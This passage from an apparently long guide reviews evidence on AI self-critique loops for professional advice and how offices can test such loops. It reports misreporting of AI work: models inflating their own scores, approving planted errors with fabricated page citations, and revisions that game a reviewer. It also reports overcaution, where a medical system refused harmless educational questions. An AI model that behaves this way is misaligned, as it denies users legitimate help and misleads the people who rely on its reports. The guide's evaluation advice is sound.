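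Running several independent reviews is an alternative to repeating one. When Song kept only the findings that at least two of three separate reviews reported, F1 was 39.3%, compared with 37.6% for one review, a small gain for three times the work. This filter also discards any real fault that only one reviewer noticed, so a person who can check each finding may prefer to read all three lists.

### Stopping rules and how they fail

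A fixed number of cycles is the easiest rule to follow and limits the cost, but it can mean rewriting a good letter needlessly or stopping while a poor one still has a serious fault. No single number suits every model. With eight solutions per problem, Bilal and colleagues got the best results on one test after four rounds with Qwen2.5-1.5B and after two with Ministral-8B, though the differences amount to only a few questions. A high limit is hard to justify if the loop has no source or checklist, because five unguided turns on RefineBench raised no model's score by more than 2.6 points.

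A user could instead stop when a review reports no new serious fault. This rule depends on the reviewer's severity labels, which are a rough guide. In Song's later data, same-model reviewers rated 54.5% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 28.2% of their incorrect ones. A false alarm labelled serious can keep the loop running, and a real fault labelled mild can end it too early. The rule works better if the user counts a fault as serious only after confirming it.

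The model's statement that the text is finished is an even weaker reason to stop. Wang-Lin and colleagues' models kept reporting bugs in correct programs, so a loop that runs until the model reports no problems may never end. It can also end for the wrong reason. Some programs stopped changing because the model reported a bug and then replaced the passage with identical text, or tried to replace a passage that wasn't in the program.

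Wu, Xu and colleagues propose treating the loop as settled when two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text and alter its length by less than 3%. This is a reasonable way to avoid pointless rewording, but it can't detect errors. The tenant's letter could settle with the wrong deadline in it, and deleting the word "not" could reverse a sentence's meaning while barely affecting either measurement.

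The strongest of these rules is to stop when the draft passes an external check. Pipeline Mag contrasts the needless repairs with a study by Johin Johny Arimbur, in which seven models received the actual error message after each failed attempt at a program. With up to five attempts, all seven improved, with gains of 4.9 to 30.0 percentage points depending on the model and test.

A check covers only what it measures, and repeatedly revising a letter to satisfy one check can make it look better than it is. In a study by Ellington and colleagues, the score that Claude Opus 5 calculated for its own programs was higher than the true score in 102 of 153 attempts, even without repeated revision. When the loop ends, someone should check the letter against at least one criterion that the model wasn't trying to satisfy.

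### Keeping a short loop under control

Once the user has confirmed which findings are right, asking for edits to the affected passages is safer than asking for a new version of the whole text. Chen and colleagues' agents lost content outside the requested changes, and Laban and colleagues found restructuring harder than local edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues found that single-passage edits did more damage than full rewrites, but their models chose what to change without any confirmed fault, and each edit could clash with code elsewhere in the program. Their finding is a reason to confirm faults first and to reread the whole letter after the edits.

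Models can also mishandle a narrow request. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) tested 12 models on code edits that required only deletions, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, failed 21% of the tasks. Most models tended to leave in something they should have removed, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often removed too much or changed something else. A comparison with the previous version should therefore cover both the requested change and the text around it. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) applies the same standard to office documents, where an edit has to make every required update and preserve the protected content. The user can change a single date or sentence by hand.

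Keeping every version takes almost no effort and makes most mistakes reversible. Some of Wang-Lin and colleagues' programs kept switching between correct and incorrect, so the last version isn't always the best. Comparing each version with the one before it also makes it easier to find sudden losses like those in Laban and colleagues' documents. When Ellington and colleagues let a separate session choose among all the rounds of a run, the chosen programs averaged 0.94, close to the 0.95 from always picking the best round. Picking by the score on the set-aside data did equally well. For advice, the user should also compare the final version with the first draft, because a qualification can disappear over several small edits.

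The review request should also say that "no faults found" is an acceptable answer, though the evidence for this is weaker. Zhang's neutral instruction did less harm than the more forceful ones, but Wang-Lin and colleagues' models damaged many correct programs even though they could answer "None". A reviewer that objects less often also isn't necessarily a better judge. When the researchers weakened an internal signal in Qwen associated with finding bugs, the model stopped editing, which preserved all the correct programs but improved none of the faulty ones.

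## What is known about medical, legal and other professional advice

Most results on self-critique loops so far come from mathematics, code and puzzles. Researchers who study professional advice use exam questions with an answer key, written advice graded against an expert's checklist, or finished work judged by practitioners. Exam questions have given the most direct tests of a critique loop. The tests closest to a real client's problem mostly grade one finished answer, so they measure the quality of the advice but not whether a second pass would improve it.

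### Self-review on medical exams

In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) ran a loop on three sets of medical questions. MedQA comes from US licensing exams, HeadQA from Spanish specialist exams and PubMedQA from research paper abstracts.

GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini first reasoned step by step and chose an answer. Each model then received a second prompt containing the question, its answer and its reasoning, with instructions to act as a critical reviewer. It could accept the answer, which ended the loop, or write new reasoning and choose again. The loop ran for at most ten reviews. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

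| Test | Questions | GPT-4o, first answer | GPT-4o, after the loop | GPT-4o-mini, first answer | GPT-4o-mini, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 71.6 | 69.6 |

GPT-4o gained about 13 correct answers on MedQA but lost two on HeadQA and nine on PubMedQA, for a net gain of about two across all 2,017 questions. GPT-4o-mini gained about five. The accuracy figures don't show how many answers switched in each direction, so we can't tell from them whether changes this small are more than chance.

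The break-even formula does limit what the two rates could have been. GPT-4o started at 87.8% on MedQA, so its recovery rate there had to be more than seven times its harm rate for the score to rise. On PubMedQA, where it started at 70.8%, a recovery rate 2.4 times the harm rate would have been enough to break even, but the actual rate was lower than that. The PubMedQA result is more worrying because GPT-4o got a larger share of its first answers wrong there than on the other two tests, which left the loop more room to help.

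One reason is that, on every test, GPT-4o accepted more than 85% of its first answers without changes. On PubMedQA, that was at least 425 of 500 answers, but only 354 of the 500 were right. So even if it accepted every right answer, it must also have accepted at least 71 of the 146 wrong ones.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that a second look can expose an inconsistency the model missed in a multi-step diagnosis, as on MedQA, but is less useful when the model has misread evidence, as on PubMedQA. They didn't test this explanation. Further reviews didn't help much. Accuracy usually settled after a few, and the smaller model's score on MedQA went up and down.

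These models are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, when most leading models did not yet reason at length before answering. A current model would probably get more of the questions right at first, which would make it harder for a loop to correct as many answers as it spoils, but it might also be a better reviewer. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. Multiple-choice questions also can't measure what advice leaves out.

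Developers can also train a model to reflect. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with small open models in *MedReflect*. They collected wrong medical answers and had a model write a question about each mistake, answer it and correct the original answer. They kept an example only if the reflection led to the known right answer in at least 80% of repeated trials. After training on as few as 2,000 examples, the models did better on most of the medical exams.

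That result is consistent with the weak results from prompting. The models learned from reflections that were selected using an answer key, so their training included outside information about what a good correction looks like. A user who types "check your answer" doesn't give the model that kind of information.

### Advice graded with physicians' checklists

HealthBench Professional, a test from OpenAI, is much closer to advice. As *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it, the test has 525 cases, and in each one a model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. A model then grades the reply against a checklist that physicians developed for that case, adding points for some criteria and subtracting them for others. If a case is worth 20 points, a reply that earns 14 and loses 2 for a dangerous suggestion scores 12 out of 20, or 60%.

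The cases are harder than a clinician's usual questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. So a score of 60 doesn't mean that 40% of everyday answers are bad.

The first four scores in the table come from the launch in spring 2026. The later scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), except those for the Claude models, which come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

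| Author of the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |

OpenAI first published a score of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, then corrected it after finding a fault in the set-up. OpenAI also ran the Claude models itself, used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, and substituted Opus 5's reply whenever a provider refusal blocked Fable 5.1. Small gaps between different companies' models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

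GPT-5.4 scored 10.9 points higher inside a product designed for clinicians than outside it, a larger gain than any unaided loop produced in the medical exam study. But the two scores don't show which part of the product accounts for the gain, and neither compares a draft with its revision.

The physicians' score also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI chose many of the cases because they were difficult for models, so the selection probably didn't favour the models. But a physician answering a colleague may leave out things they both know, and answers earn no credit on a checklist for points left unsaid. The models' replies met more of the criteria, but this doesn't show how patients would fare.

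### Why a longer revision can look better

Most findings in a critique ask for something to be added, so a loop tends to make a draft longer. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, even if the clinician then has to search for the important part. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length:

adjusted score = unadjusted score − 1.47 × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment for length. The 1,185 characters above 2,000 lowered the score by 3.5 points, to 64.7. The same formula adds points to replies shorter than 2,000 characters. The models' prompts don't mention the penalty.

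If a loop lengthens a reply from 3,000 to 4,000 characters and raises its unadjusted score from 60 to 62, the adjusted score falls from 57.1 to 56.1. On this test, a revision must raise the unadjusted score by about three points for every 1,000 characters it adds to keep the adjusted score from falling.

The penalty is larger on the original HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of 5,000 health conversations, and it changes the order of the models. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with replies of 2,313 characters, and GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 with replies of 1,760. After the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5. On HealthBench Hard, the penalty is 3.92 points for every extra 500 characters. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes that test as a set of 1,000 especially difficult cases.

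The length adjustment penalizes a paragraph of padding and a warning about a dangerous symptom equally if they are the same length. A revision gains 1.47 points by cutting 500 characters, so it can delete a useful qualification and still score higher if the criterion it then fails was worth less than that. Anyone judging a loop by this score should also check which criteria the revision gained and lost.

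### A medical system with a final check

In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) ran a multi-step system on all 525 HealthBench Professional cases. The first step gathers information with 14 tools, including databases of medical papers and drugs. Later steps choose a set of instructions for the specialty, work out the clinical content and write the reply. A final step checks the reply's safety and format. The system uses Google's Gemini models, and its developer, TietAI, employs both researchers.

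It scored 62.7, compared with 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. This looks like support for a final review, but there are several reasons to doubt it:

- The systems use different models, so the design may not explain the difference.
- Cruz and Rey-Blanco themselves say that the lead is too small to be decisive.
- Their scoring formula has no length adjustment. The system usually aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and at 3,000 the adjustment would take away 2.9 points of the 3.7-point lead.
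- The version that added the final check also changed how the system kept its replies short.

Changing the grader shifted the system's score by almost as much as its lead. The same system scored 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the grader instead of GPT-5.4.

In 115 of the cases, the clinician sends a follow-up message, such as a request to turn the previous answer into a table. At first, the test program passed only that last message to the system. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco passed on the whole conversation, the score rose from 52.2 to 58.5 without any change to the system. Nearly all of that gain came from the 115 cases, so their scores must have risen by almost 29 points on average. No critique could have recovered a topic that the model had never seen, so a review likewise needs to include the client's messages from the start.

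The system also checked whether a drug was unsafe for a particular patient, such as loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, for someone with a fever. This check was meant for prescriptions, discharge notes and similar documents. When it was applied to every kind of request, the score on a sample of 50 cases fell by 13.8 points because the system began refusing harmless educational questions that mentioned a drug. A safety criterion in a checklist should therefore state which requests it applies to.

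In an analysis of the points the system failed to earn, 94% involved missing specialist knowledge. A clinical guideline or a specialist's checklist is more likely than another general review to supply that knowledge.

The way a test combines its criteria also affects how much a second pass appears to help. In PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also describes, models work with simulated patient records, and a case counts as solved only if the model passes every checkpoint. The 100 cases have 670 checkpoints, an average of 6.7 per case. If a model passed each checkpoint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve about 49% of cases of that average size (0.9^6.7). If a second pass raised the 90% to 95%, the model would solve about 71% of them, while a test that averaged the checkpoints would show a gain of only five percentage points.

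The better measure depends on the advice. A tenant's letter with one minor omission is still useful, but a prescription for the right drug at the wrong dose isn't.

### Work that practitioners judge

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. Other physicians compared these replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated the replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model available to free users, above those from both the physicians and the older models. Its replies were less likely to miss warning signs, fail to ask for needed context or overlook local healthcare arrangements.

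OpenAI tested its own product and graded only finished replies. The result still matters for self-critique loops because missing context and missed warning signs are the kind of omission reviewers find hardest to catch. If newer models leave fewer of these omissions in the first draft, a second pass has less to add.

*GDPval*, a 2025 OpenAI study, came closer to testing self-review on professional work. It used tasks from 44 occupations, including law, accounting, financial advice and nursing. Experienced professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In one experiment, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a longer prompt with instructions to check its work carefully, including by converting its files to images and looking at them. The professionals then preferred the model's work about five percentage points more often.

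Much of the visible improvement was in presentation. The checks removed stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of the PDF files, and serious formatting errors in slides became less common. A model can detect such faults by looking at the page, but it can't detect a wrong tax rule that way. OpenAI also let the model make several attempts and had a model choose the best, so self-checking may not account for the whole gain. Because the model checked its work before handing it over, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a separate critique of a finished draft.

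*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The tasks, such as graphic design and planning a research project, required models to gather context and use tools, which exam questions don't. The researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average.

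A second round in November covered six models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

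A model can average 82% and still fail every task because work can meet most of the criteria but lack something it needs to be usable. On the research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the most important findings, reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which weakens the argument for using a loop to address the reliance on first attempts. A model with that preference may revise little, or may rewrite the text without fixing the weakness that a colleague would notice first. Someone who asks for a second attempt is therefore better off naming the weakness than asking the model to find one. Epoch didn't compare attempts with and without a critique, so its results are better evidence of the problem than of any particular remedy.

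### What a human expert adds

If a model judges its own advice poorly, a professional could edit the draft instead. OpenAI tested this with the original HealthBench in 2025. Physicians wrote some replies unaided and others with models' replies as references. They improved on the replies from older models but couldn't improve on those from newer ones, such as o3 and GPT-4.1. Unaided physicians often scored below the models.

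Those models are now well over a year old, and today's drafts would probably be no easier to improve by the same measure. The measure is narrow, though. An editor may earn few points for making a reply easier to follow and may lose points for removing an unnecessary paragraph. Still, physicians helped set the criteria, and the grading was reasonably sound, since GPT-4.1's marks agreed with physicians' marks about as well as the physicians' marks agreed with each other.

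The physicians also had only the conversation to work from, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, look up earlier test results and ask why the patient stopped taking a drug. Much of what an expert adds to advice is information missing from the draft, and the test did not measure that contribution. The result is therefore good evidence that a physician who only polishes the text of a strong draft may add little, but weak evidence about how much a physician who knows the patient would add.

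According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, a model that reviewed patients' medicines in Britain's National Health Service in 2025 detected every case with a clinical problem but resolved only 46.9% completely. It failed mainly because it applied guidelines without regard to the patient's circumstances. A clinician was still needed to decide what to do about the problems it found.

HealthBench also gives a reason for a human to read even a strong model's draft. When OpenAI collected 16 replies from o3 to the same question, the worst scored about a third lower than the average. A user who requests a single draft can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones. Requesting another in a fresh session might reveal this, but the measurement doesn't show how often a reader would recognise the better reply.

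A housing adviser's time is therefore better spent on the facts of the tenant's case than on the wording of the letter. The adviser may know how the local court treats repainting charges, or may ask whether the tenant ever signed an inventory. The model can then rewrite the letter.

### Law, tax and finance

There is less direct evidence on self-critique loops in law and business than in medicine. In law, the closest evidence comes from RefineBench's bar-exam essays, where some models improved their answers unaided but GPT-5 didn't. In business, Ling and colleagues' revised company briefs received higher ratings, but experts' judgements had guided the revisions. GDPval includes both fields, but its self-checking result is an average over many occupations, so a lawyer or an accountant can't assume the same gain.

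A research head at Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, says on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model points out unsupported assumptions in legal work. That would be valuable in a reviewer, but the claim is a customer's impression from early testing, with no count of how many assumptions the model missed or wrongly questioned.

Another kind of loop revises the model's standing instructions instead of the draft. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, tested one on several kinds of work, including legal and financial reasoning. Before each practice task, a model writes a checklist from the task description. It then does the task, and a reviewing model marks each item as met or unmet. The system then proposes changes to its instructions, prioritizing criteria it used to meet but has just started to miss.

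The system keeps a change only if its gains on the practice tasks outweigh its losses. If a new rule helps with some tasks and harms others, the system can limit the rule to the situations where it helps. Zhang and colleagues report that this approach improved performance consistently, whereas earlier methods that edited their own instructions often made the model worse over time. When the model later does real work, it makes a single attempt without review.

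A small law or accounting practice could do something similar by hand. If reviews repeatedly show that letters omit the date on which a legal period starts, the practice can add that requirement to the prompt for every future draft, then test the new prompt on a few old cases to see whether anything else got worse. This takes less work than reviewing every letter for the same omission, though someone still has to check that the date is correct.

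None of these studies asked lawyers, tax advisers or financial planners to compare advice to a client with the same model's unaided revision of it. HealthBench Professional and the two practitioner studies from OpenAI's health team and Epoch didn't make that comparison in their own fields either. The case for a loop in these professions therefore rests on the parts of the job that resemble tasks researchers have tested. A tax adviser has good reason to expect help with a missed checklist item or an arithmetic error, but much less reason to expect a model to notice, unprompted, that it has misjudged whether a client counts as resident in the country.

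## Testing a loop before relying on it

A clinic, law office or advice service can run the comparison that published studies of professional advice lack, because it has past cases and people who can judge the answers. Most of the work is choosing a fair comparison and not reading too much into a small difference.

### Setting up the test

The office starts with past cases whose answers are known to be good, for example because a senior adviser checked them. Someone also has to confirm that those answers are still correct. The test should use each client's original message, with its gaps and irrelevant details, because a tidier version would be easier to answer. Routine and unusual cases should appear in roughly the proportions the office sees, since recovery and harm rates depend on the mix.

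Before the test, experts write down what a good answer to each case must contain, which alternatives they would accept and which mistakes would be serious. Wu and colleagues collected three expert ratings for every possible action in their medical test. A small office could use two people, with a third to settle disagreements.

The office needs one set of cases for adjusting its prompts and another for testing them. Wu and colleagues trained two models on the public part of their test, and both scored almost perfectly on that part but not on the private one. Similarly, a prompt adjusted until it handles 30 old cases well may work only on those 30.

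The model then writes one draft per case, and every version of the loop starts from a copy of that draft, so that no version can win because it started with better drafts. The drafting prompt should include every instruction and source that the reviewer will have. The loop must not use the known answers, even to decide when to stop.

Someone who isn't grading removes phrases that show an answer was revised, such as "in response to the review", and shuffles the answers. Ling and colleagues randomly labelled their three versions of each company brief, and every professional rated all three. Even so, more than 70% of the raters agreed on the best version for only 7 of the 50 questions. Having two experts separately mark each answer against the written criteria is therefore safer than asking which version they prefer.

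These grades don't measure how people use the text. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians gave better answers with AI help, but they often left out useful recommendations that the model had made. If staff will edit the loop's output before a client sees it, the experts should grade some of the edited versions too.

### What to compare the loop with

Comparing the revision with the first draft shows whether the loop helps, but not whether it is a good use of the money. Kamoi and colleagues treat these as separate research questions. To claim that self-correction beats other methods, they require a comparison with strong alternatives at a similar computing cost. For an office, that means grading these alternatives alongside the loop:

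| Alternative | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The first draft | Whether the loop improves the answer at all |
| Several independent drafts for the same money, from which someone picks one | Whether new attempts are a better use of the budget |
| One draft at higher reasoning effort, for about the same money | Whether more work before answering does the same job |

If one draft costs 10 cents and a full cycle of drafting, reviewing and revising costs 30, a fair test compares the cycle with three drafts. The cost should include the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, because the model has to read the draft again to review it.

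*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It compared Self-Refine, run for three rounds of critique and revision, with a majority vote among independent answers, and both methods generated the same number of tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Test | One answer | Self-Refine | Majority vote at equal cost |
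|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons, covering seven methods and three model sizes. No method was reliably better than the vote, and ten results were reliably worse. But with 150 questions per test, only differences of about five or six points or more could be reliably detected. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and all the questions had short answers that a program could count. Bilal and colleagues found gains from combining critiques with a vote, but this doesn't contradict Mirzaei's results, because their comparison matched the number of starting solutions, not the amount of computation.

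Three letters can't be combined by majority vote, so the office has to pick one the way it would in real use, perhaps by asking an adviser who hasn't seen the known answer to choose. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) sets a similar standard for critiques. One answer followed by nine revisions has to beat both a single answer and ten independent ones, with the same judging model picking the best answer from each set of ten.

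Letting the model pick the best draft can waste the extra drafts. Mirzaei asked models to choose the best of their own eight answers, then compared this with taking the most common answer among the same eight. On competition mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% with its own choices and 69.3% with the most common answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. A leading model may therefore choose well enough.

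### How many cases the test needs

Suppose an office tests a loop on 200 cases and 160 of the first drafts are correct. The loop corrects 14 of the 40 wrong drafts but introduces errors into 8 of the 160 correct ones. The number of correct drafts rises from 160 to 166, or from 80% to 83%.

An exact McNemar test shows how easily chance could produce a gain like this. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the steps. The test ignores the 178 cases where the draft and the revision were both right or both wrong, since these favour neither, and uses the other 22. If the loop were as likely to break an answer as to repair one, each of the 22 would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of at least 14 repairs would be 14.3%. The test doubles this figure to include equally lopsided results in the other direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.29.

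Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. With 22 changed answers, that would take 17 repairs and 5 breakages. The loop's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 7.6, so a p-value of 0.29 doesn't show that the loop is useless.

The office needs two figures from this first test to work out how many cases a conclusive test would require. One is the share of cases that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which was 22 of 200, or 0.11. The other is the gain in accuracy, which was 0.03.

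cases needed ≈ 7.85 × share that changed ÷ gain²

The number 7.85 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.11 ÷ 0.0009, or about 960 cases. The exact test is slightly stricter than this approximation, so it needs a few more cases.

According to the formula, a test with 200 cases has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is about 6.6 points or more. A real gain of 3 points would be statistically significant in roughly one in five such tests. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the same formula for tests of video models and warns that finding no significant difference with 200 cases establishes very little.

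The office would need many more cases if the drafts and the revisions came from different cases, about 2,600 for each. Kotawala (2026) also warns about online and textbook calculators built for separate groups in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. With three of the five tools tested, a common shortcut for adapting the result to paired data gives only half the number of cases needed.

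Few offices have 960 suitable cases. Scoring 200 letters on ten criteria each gives 2,000 judgements, but these can't be counted as separate cases. The criteria for one letter all depend on the same draft and the same client's facts, so one misunderstanding can affect several of them. Kotawala found that this kind of grouping mattered on a large benchmark. There, 4 of 9 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to resolve, and the number rose to 6 when the calculation allowed for questions coming from the same subject. It is better to give each letter one score, such as the share of criteria it meets, and compare the two scores for each case.

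The office should also fix the number of cases and the main comparison in advance. If it tests five versions of a loop and none of them works, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will look significant, assuming the results are independent. Adding cases until a result becomes significant also raises the chance of a false positive.

### Counting serious harms separately

The average score can rise while the advice becomes more dangerous. Suppose 4 of the 200 drafts contain a mistake that could seriously harm a client. The loop corrects one of those drafts, but 3 of the 8 answers it breaks now contain such a mistake. The number of dangerous answers rises from 4 to 6, even though the average score is 3 points higher.

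Weighting broken answers more heavily than repaired ones helps a little, but with a single weight, a clumsy omission still counts as much as a fatal dose. The office should report the number of seriously harmful answers separately and read each one.

In the medical test by Wu and colleagues, experts rated the benefit of each action and the severity of the harm it could cause. They applied these ratings to helpful actions that a system left out as well as to harmful ones it recommended. The best system's recommendations carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% of cases, compared with 37% for recommending nothing. The 37% is a useful baseline because a loop that deletes every risky statement may look safe if the graders count only harmful recommendations.

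Serious harms are rare, so a small test can easily miss them. If a loop seriously harmed 1.5% of clients, a test of 200 cases would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Finding no serious harm is therefore only partly reassuring, and a service that handles thousands of cases a year needs to keep checking after the test ends.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A planted-error test is quicker because it checks only the reviewer. The office takes good answers, adds known mistakes and counts how many the reviewer finds. For the tenant's letter, someone could change the deposit amount in one copy, cite another state's law in a second and delete the advice about cleaning from a third.

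The reviewer should also see the unaltered letter, or a reviewer that objects to everything will get a perfect score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes a good design, with one clean copy of each research paper and three faulty ones. Each faulty copy had at most four errors, so that it resembled an ordinary paper, and the errors ranged from subtle to blatant. In Litvak's test, which had no such check, GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 704 comments while finding 66 planted errors, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were right.

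The main weakness of these tests is that invented errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Litvak's first set was so easy that it couldn't separate the leading models. A second set, made by deleting information, was much harder. Both sets contained planted errors in the same kind of paper, so a reviewer's score depends heavily on who wrote the errors.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested how well review systems find invented and real errors. They made 1,164 faulty versions of 257 AI papers, each containing one contradiction written by a model. Their own review system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that had been withdrawn because of real mistakes, it found a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal notice only 26% of the time. All four systems they tested did worse on the real mistakes.

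Part of that gap may also exist because the withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning papers, and because some withdrawal notices were too vague to match with a finding. But people who read 50 of the invented errors judged that 34% didn't fit the sentences around them, which could have made those errors easier to detect.

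Errors can look realistic and still be too simple. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 83.7% of a model's faulty programs for students' work, but most of the model's mistakes were neat, single slips, such as a wrong condition. The students' mistakes were more varied.

The best source of errors is therefore the office's own files. Whenever an expert corrects a model's draft, the office can keep the uncorrected version for later tests. Planted errors are still useful for comparing two reviewers on the same texts or ruling out one that misses obvious mistakes, but they are poor predictors of how many real faults a reviewer will catch.

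### When a model can do the grading

Experts need a long time to grade several versions of 200 answers, but a model can do part of the grading if the criteria are specific. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge whether an answer meets a given criterion, using 3,486 examples, and compared different ways of grading on a subset of them. The table shows GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. A grader that marks every criterion as met scores 50%.

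| What the grader judges | Verdict only | Reasons first, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The whole checklist at once | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| One criterion at a time | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Judging one criterion at a time requires a separate request for each, but it makes the choice of grader matter less. When three models graded the same answers against the whole checklist at once, without giving reasons, their overall scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they judged each criterion separately and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

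On examples with harder criteria, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 56%, barely better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8%, but it was one of the two models whose agreement decided the correct verdicts for those examples, so its score is probably too high. When people checked 160 of the verdicts, they agreed with 85%. Newer models may well do better. However, the criteria concerned whether an answer followed instructions, which a model can judge correctly without knowing whether a medical claim is true.

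A model can reasonably grade whether the tenant's letter asks for the inventory or states the right deposit amount. An expert should decide whether the advice suits the tenant and whether a mistake is serious.

Before using a model as a grader, the office should compare the model's grades with experts' grades on a sample that contains both good and bad answers. Teo and colleagues found that their grader, o3, correctly reported that a review had found no planted error in 99.9% of cases where the paper contained none. When a review had found the planted error, o3 recognised this in 86.8% of cases, so a reviewer that found 80% of errors would appear to find about 69%.

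The grader should also be a different model from the reviewer in the loop. *Review Arcade* (2026) describes a loop in which one model reviews a paper and another edits it in response, and calls revisions aimed only at satisfying the reviewer "gaming". An advice loop can do this by accident. If the reviewer favors long lists of warnings, the revision will contain more of them, and the same model will give it a higher grade if it is also the grader. Using a different grader reduces this problem, but models from different developers share many errors, so experts should still grade a random sample of the answers.

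### Signs that a loop is failing

Some problems are visible without a full test, both before the office adopts a loop and afterwards.

| Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| The text gets longer but contains no new facts | List the facts in the draft and the revision, then compare the lists |
| The wording becomes more confident without a new source | Look for lost words such as "may" and ask what evidence justified each change |
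| The findings change from run to run | Review the same draft three times in fresh sessions |
| The reviewer never approves an answer | Give it several answers that experts consider good |
| The reviewer always approves | Give it answers with serious known errors |

A longer, more confident letter can mislead people as well as models because it looks like better work. OpenAI's medical tests penalize length for a similar reason.

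Some variation between runs is normal, and Song's fresh-session results varied a lot. But when Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, the extra runs caught no additional errors, so a reviewer can be more consistent than Song's. The office should save the unedited output of every run so that it never has to discard one as unverifiable, as Song did.

A reviewer that always approves is easy to miss because nothing appears to go wrong. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model tries again only if it judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest model approved its answers to all 300 questions, so it never tried again. The method still scored 74.0% on school mathematics, slightly above a single ordinary answer, and the lack of retries made it look efficient. A differently worded review question might have produced some rejections, but only counting the approvals would have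 revealed the problem.

A model can also give convincing details when it approves an error. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information from ten documents and asked a model to check it. The model confirmed nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also approved 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers for them. Anyone testing a reviewer should open a few of the pages it cites.

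A loop that passes these checks can still change later. Litvak points out that developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a reviewer may suddenly become stricter or more lenient. The office can keep a few dozen cases with known faults and some good answers, and run them again every month or whenever the approval rate shifts.
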